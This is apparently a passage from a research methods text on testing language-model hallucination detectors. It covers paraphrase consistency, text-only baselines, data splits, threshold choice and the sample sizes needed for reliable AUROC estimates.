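| Single prompt, layers | Nothing | JSD between two layers |

Repeating a prompt leaves the hidden states at its last token the same, apart from small numerical differences. A JSD between repetitions would therefore have to come from the answer tokens.

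The model under test should write every answer itself, with no reference answer in the prompt. People should check the labels, or at least a sample large enough to estimate the judge's error rate. Refusals need a separate category, and each question should have only one correct answer. Seo and colleagues cite a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field that accepts only "physics", so a model that gives another of his fields is counted as hallucinating.

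People should also check that the rewordings keep the meaning, and every detector that uses rewordings should receive the same ones. Questions that the model reliably answers correctly would provide the baseline. The researchers could report separately on errors that persist under rewording and errors that don't. Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings are enough to sort errors this way, since the resulting labels agree well with those from 30 (a kappa of about 0.8). The detector must not use those same ten, or its score would be partly circular.

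Each detector should also beat the best prediction from text alone. Kazei applied this rule to probes that predict whether an answer will be correct, comparing each with the strongest of four classifiers that were given only information about the question. On Qwen3-1.7B, hidden states improved accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. On Llama 3.2 3B, they improved it by 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions. The same kind of probe may therefore detect mostly features of the question in one model and something closer to knowledge in another. For a detector that rewords questions, the text-only classifier should be given both wordings, because obscure questions may also get clumsier rewordings.

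All versions of a question should go in either the training data or the test data, not both. Otherwise a probe could memorize the answer from one wording and recognize it in another. Researchers should choose the layer, the threshold, and which side of the threshold marks an answer as false before they look at the test data, then repeat the test on another model and another kind of question. They should also report how well the detector itself identifies false answers, a figure that is missing for DSSP-RAG.

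The test also has to be large. With 50 true and 50 false answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.09, which is larger than the advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for rewording on open questions. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about 0.02. If self-consistent errors make up a fifth of a model's false answers, researchers would have to collect about 5,000 false answers to get 1,000 self-consistent ones.
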